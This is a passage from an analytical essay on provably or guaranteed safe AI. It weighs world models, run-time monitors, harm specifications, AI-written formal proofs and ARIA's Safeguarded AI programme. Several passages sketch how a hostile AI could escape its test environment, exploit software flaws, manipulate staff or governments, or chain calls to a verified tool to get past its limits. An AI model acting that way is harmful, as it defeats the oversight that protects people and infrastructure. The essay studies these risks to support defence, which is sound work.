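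Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact, provided it is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows at least everything the real system can do. The tank's real inflow may be 0.17 metres a minute or vary from one minute to the next, and the proof holds as long as the inflow stays within the range. She also mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most humans. As Ammann acknowledges, however, nobody certified how wrong the springs could be, so the example shows that a rough model can be useful, but not that it can be proved sound.

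Her second safeguard is a run-time monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches control to a simpler, more cautious backup system when the two disagree. If the water rises by 0.4 metres in a minute, the model is wrong and the monitor can shut off the pump. But if the level is 9.4 metres and a fault adds 0.7 before the next reading, the tank overflows before the monitor detects anything. The backup also has to work. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so a backup has to bring the car to a stop. No such backup would exist after the release of a prepotent system, because by definition no group of people could stop or reverse its actions.

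The guarantee depends on assumptions, and the monitor checks some of them. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore too harsh when he says, in a comment on Ammann's post, that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had ...". He has a stronger case when he doubts that anyone can build over-approximations tight enough to prove something useful, and he asks for a demonstration.

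An engineer can check a model of a tank by measuring the pump, but people are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the AI system is safe for all of them. But if the set includes everything a person might do after an AI system has deceived or threatened them, almost nothing a persuasive system says can be proved safe. If the set leaves some of those behaviours out, the guarantee may be false. Ammann accepts that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individuals do.

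Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can ever carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity. But that would show that the AI system can have such a model, and its developers might still lack one or be unable to audit the one they have.

### Missing data

Even with a perfect model of physics, one needs to know the initial state of the world. Dickson argues that a proof would require complete, detailed data about the relevant parts of it. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

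Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data. The proof about the tank requires only that the water starts no higher than 10 metres, which a rough measurement can establish.

This is convincing where small uncertainties stay small, but in a chaotic system they grow. An uncertainty of one millimetre that doubles at every step exceeds a metre after ten steps, and a sound model has to allow for the whole range. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI does not suit domains where chaotic dynamics dominate. In other domains, Dickson asks for more data than a proof needs, although someone still has to find the limits.

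### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a general definition of harm. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility that counts as normal. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome. If the default is 0.7, an action that leads to 0.4 is harmful if another action would have led to 0.6. The definition is precise, but whether an action counts as harmful depends on who sets the utilities and the default. Applying the definition also requires a model that can predict what the alternative would have caused. Dalrymple and colleagues say that doing this in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

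DNA synthesis has become the main test case. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design would not synthesize anything unless it was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists still do not understand much of the genetic material in the human body. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not the system itself, to determine which sequences are safe, and for the synthesizer to be provably unable to make any others. That property is far easier to prove, but much narrower than what they promised in their 2023 paper.

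Dalrymple and colleagues likewise mention synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of banned pathogens would let through a new one. Omohundro's list of permitted sequences would block it, but would also block a new medicine until the board approved it.

Ammann proposes an intermediate approach that would not require simulating a whole body. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, could let the virus in. The check would err on the side of caution and rule out some useful gene therapies. She admits that it is too hard for current methods. It would also cover only one kind of harm, missing toxins, which can kill without entering cells as a virus does, and viruses that destroy crops without infecting people.

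Software poses the same problem. Suppose an AI system writes a program that sends ordinary requests to another company's server, and their sequence triggers an unknown bug. The program may meet every specification the AI system's developers wrote. To prove that it could never trigger such a bug, they would need a model of every server it might contact, including the undiscovered bugs. They could more easily prove that the program contacts only approved servers, or the server's owner could prove that no series of requests can break the server.

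Narrower properties are therefore a good answer to the claim that nothing about safety is provable. Ammann adds that a specification can define states a system must avoid without describing everything people value. But such a specification protects only against the states it rules out. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could together protect a great deal, especially critical infrastructure. That may be true, but those guarantees would not settle Critch and Krueger's original question of whether a particular system would overthrow human society after its release.

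### Guarantees that expire

Dickson also expects any guarantees about the physical world to last only for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deliberately limiting how long an AI system runs. It would shut down or switch to a safe mode at the end of that time unless someone could verify it again by then.

Ammann describes a version that needs to check only about two steps ahead. An advanced controller runs the system, with a simple one as backup. The verifier has to prove only that the simple controller could still return the system to safety after the next steps, not that the advanced one will always be safe. If those steps would leave the simple controller unable to do so, it takes over immediately.

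Short periods make the proofs easier, but they do not remove the risk from a faulty model. With e = 0.001, each period of 100 steps is safe with probability of at least 0.90. Over ten such periods, this lower bound falls to 0.37, the same as for a single run of 1,000 steps. Repeated verification improves on a single long run only if people find and correct the model's errors between periods.

Recoverability can also disappear slowly. In Critch and Krueger's example, a machine becomes hard to switch off once food distribution depends on it. This would be a problem here because shutdown may not become unsafe within any single period. The world model would have to include people's growing dependence on the machine, the kind of social process for which Ammann considers the approach least suitable.

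### Public or secret specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues want outsiders to be able to read the specifications so that regulators and the public can challenge the assumptions. Rival companies or countries could also check each other's certificates even if they had little trust in each other, much as some nuclear treaties depend on each side being able to verify the other's activities. Critch and Krueger, by contrast, advise always keeping some criteria hidden from the developers when the stakes are very high.

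Developers cannot overfit to a sound proof, but if they know what they must prove, they may neglect everything else. Even without that incentive, the choice of what to prove can leave a serious gap. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a library for ZIP files. Its proofs covered compression and decompression but not the code that reads a file's header. A 156-byte file whose header gives its size as several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash, which does not contradict any of the proofs.

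A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing the properties that developers must prove and keeping further checks secret until the final deployment decision. The secret checks could focus on the parts of a system that no proof covers. But rival companies and governments could not inspect those checks in advance, so they would have to trust whoever ran them.

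## What changed once AI could write the proofs?

Guaranteed safe AI would need far more proofs than people could write by hand. The usual example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what every other program on a machine may do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its verification took 20 person-years. Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and that of the whole proof development as about 200,000 lines. When the team later added one feature, it spent about a person-year updating the proofs.

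In 2024, supporters and critics of the approach disagreed about how soon AI would take over this work. Omohundro relayed forecasts that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Dickson argued in the fourth challenge of his critique that AI would not help enough until it was too late.

### The results of 2026

Omohundro's forecast turned out to be cautious. An early report, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, described Anthropic's coding agent completing many complex proof steps, but only with an expert managing the project. Donaldson dates the main improvement to the models of late 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude had written it in 11 days, largely on its own. Mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024.

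On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

Software is a better test of Dickson's challenge than pure mathematics. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Claude wrote the proofs in a collaboration with the start-up Theorem.

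Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, using small test programs that pass each input to the library. Over a few weeks, Claude turned such tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). Fuzzing could never cover all these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

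These theorems describe a simplified computer with a RISC-V chip, a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux, running a program that does only one thing at a time. Most desktop computers and servers use other chips, and a program compiled for another chip needs its own proof. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a similar end-to-end proof for a program on x86, a type of chip that is much more common but harder to model. Claude also had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could prove anything, so those proofs cover the repaired versions, not the ones people may still be running.

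The new proofs took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, but they establish less. The seL4 team showed that the kernel behaves as a detailed specification requires, while the new theorems mostly rule out crashes. A decompression library that turned every file into zeros would pass, unless the test included an assertion comparing the result with the original. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total length of the new proofs at a billion lines, about 5,000 times the size of the seL4 development.

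So Dickson underestimated how much AI would help with proofs about ordinary software, but he may still be right about trained networks. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the automatic methods that search through cases, because even a capable language model cannot reduce the number of cases. He thinks language models are good at proofs because writing one is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard problem. A proof about a program can usually follow a structure that the program's author could explain, but a network's weights mostly offer no such structure. A better prover also doesn't supply the missing facts about rivers or human cells that a world model needs.

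### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

Like Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, these results depend on a small proof checker, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) gave this as a reason to expect AI to bring verification into the mainstream. He wrote that if a model hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

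The Riemann proof shows how far people will now rely on machine checking. One day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, although nobody had yet understood it (KIberblick, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same file, and several independently written checkers had accepted that file. One of them took about 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

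All this would have been useless if the 17 million lines had proved the wrong statement, so the communities used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had vetted that definition before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

Software rarely comes with such a definition. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a checker will accept the proof. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by using tests people had already written for other purposes. Both of the autumn's successes therefore relied on specifications that predated the proofs. If an AI system writes the specification as well as the program and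 the proof, it can put into the program anything the specification does not forbid.

### Weak specifications and hidden assumptions

As AI writes more of the proofs, the specifications and surrounding assumptions are what people still have to trust. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had an AI model translate a software toolkit into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call the method excellent for finding them. But they deny that a fully automated run can establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and specification it starts from. Their company sells verification services, which gives them a reason to stress the need for experts, though Donaldson makes the same point about checkers.

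The assumptions can be hard to notice even when they are written down. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a computation ran correctly. SP1's announcement listed the usual assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's checker, along with assumptions that memory behaves consistently, that certain lookup tables are right, and that the mechanism joining separately proved parts works. Someone who read only the words "formally verified" would probably not guess that these were unproven. Lean also lets an author declare any statement an axiom, which its checker then accepts without proof, so reviewers have to search the code for axioms. Sutherland did this for the Riemann proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

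A specification can also be correct but nearly useless. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that AI-written formal models may be accurate but very hard to prove anything about. For example, how easy it is to prove something about a sorting function can depend on whether the function starts from the front or the back of a list.

Donaldson recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including by fuzzing. For the sorting program, a tester could try the specification on the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty list as the output. The specification would accept this pair, and the tester would see that it must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This depends on somebody thinking of the right example, a weakness of testing that proofs were supposed to remove.

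### What happened to ARIA's gatekeepers

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", so its history is a partial test of that paper's approach.

ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should be released only through gatekeepers. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit for the machine learning this required. Other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

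In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the money was meant to buy would soon appear in general-purpose models anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA redirected the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification.

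ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. The first-phase projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The second phase was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than giving people a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, AI had advanced faster than the agency projected, and it could no longer assume that developers might keep dangerous general-purpose models from the public. Demonstrating a safer alternative would have less effect if the riskier models were already on sale.

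Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and keeps power grids and other physical systems as later goals.

A call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs closed on 1 July 2026. In early December, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the winners "in the coming months". Donaldson has described one award, to Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that had only recently begun. ARIA has since opened a rolling call. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify.

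ARIA changed course before anyone had built its planned gatekeeper, so it did not find that gatekeepers fail. The mistaken assumption was that companies and governments might keep powerful general-purpose systems restricted while researchers developed a safer route. Dickson's "too late" seems more accurate about this assumption than about the proofs themselves, because the progress that made proofs easier to produce also put powerful models into public use before any such gatekeeper existed.

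### Verifying the software around the AI

Most of this new work concerns ordinary software, some of which runs AI systems or defends other machines against them. Keystone, for example, deals with the programs that serve language models to millions of users. A model's next token is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, but these programs take many shortcuts to save time and memory. Donaldson and his colleagues want to prove that such a program still computes the same function. They are also concerned with flaws that could leak one customer's data to another or let an attacker shut the service down. Like the proof about Certigrad's training code, such a proof would leave open whether the model is safe, because a verified server would also reproduce any tendency to deceive people that the weights encode.

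Even so, verified software could limit what a hostile AI system can do. To break out of its test environment or take over other machines, such a system usually needs a flaw to exploit, and AI can now find such flaws easily. There is some evidence that proofs help. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Amazon has since put a verified component into its cloud. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes it as enforcing the separation between virtual machines, which let several customers share one physical computer.

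Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on internet connections, and Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a verified firewall for those connections. The operator of a water system could install one without an agreement among AI companies or a model of how people behave. This makes the plan much easier to start than a worldwide system of gatekeepers.

Even with AI writing the proofs, formal verification would still cover only part of the world's software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that old languages such as COBOL may lack the precise mathematical definition that a proof requires, and that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. Its suggestions include starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning for adoption from the beginning.

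A more basic objection is that an unaligned system can act outside the verified infrastructure. It might persuade an employee to reveal a password, and a verified login program would then correctly let it in. One of Critch and Krueger's routes to prepotence was exceptional skill at manipulating governments, which requires no software flaw. Supporters can fairly reply that a defence may be worth having even if it blocks only some attacks. That argument supports combining verification with other measures, but a partial defence falls well short of the guarantee that the earlier proposals promised.

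Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning. This objection matters less for kernels and firewalls, which were already ordinary code, than for Tegmark and Omohundro's hope of replacing most deployed networks with verified code. It would matter somewhat more if companies gave learned systems more of the work that kernels and firewalls do, because proofs could then cover a smaller share of each system.

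He also objects to relying on verified tools, because a tool becomes an agent once somebody places it in a loop. For example, a verified payment program might never send more than £100 at a time, but an AI system that can call it a thousand times can send £100,000, with the program meeting its specification on every call.

The standard way to prove properties of this kind is to show that a condition holds at the start and that every permitted action preserves it. The condition then holds after any number of actions. The developers could have the program keep a running total, then prove that the total never exceeds £100, however often the AI system calls the program. The same method can guarantee that a program never writes outside one folder. It works because the running total and the folder are inside the computer, where the program can check them before each action. The program has no similar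 way to check what the recipient does with the money.
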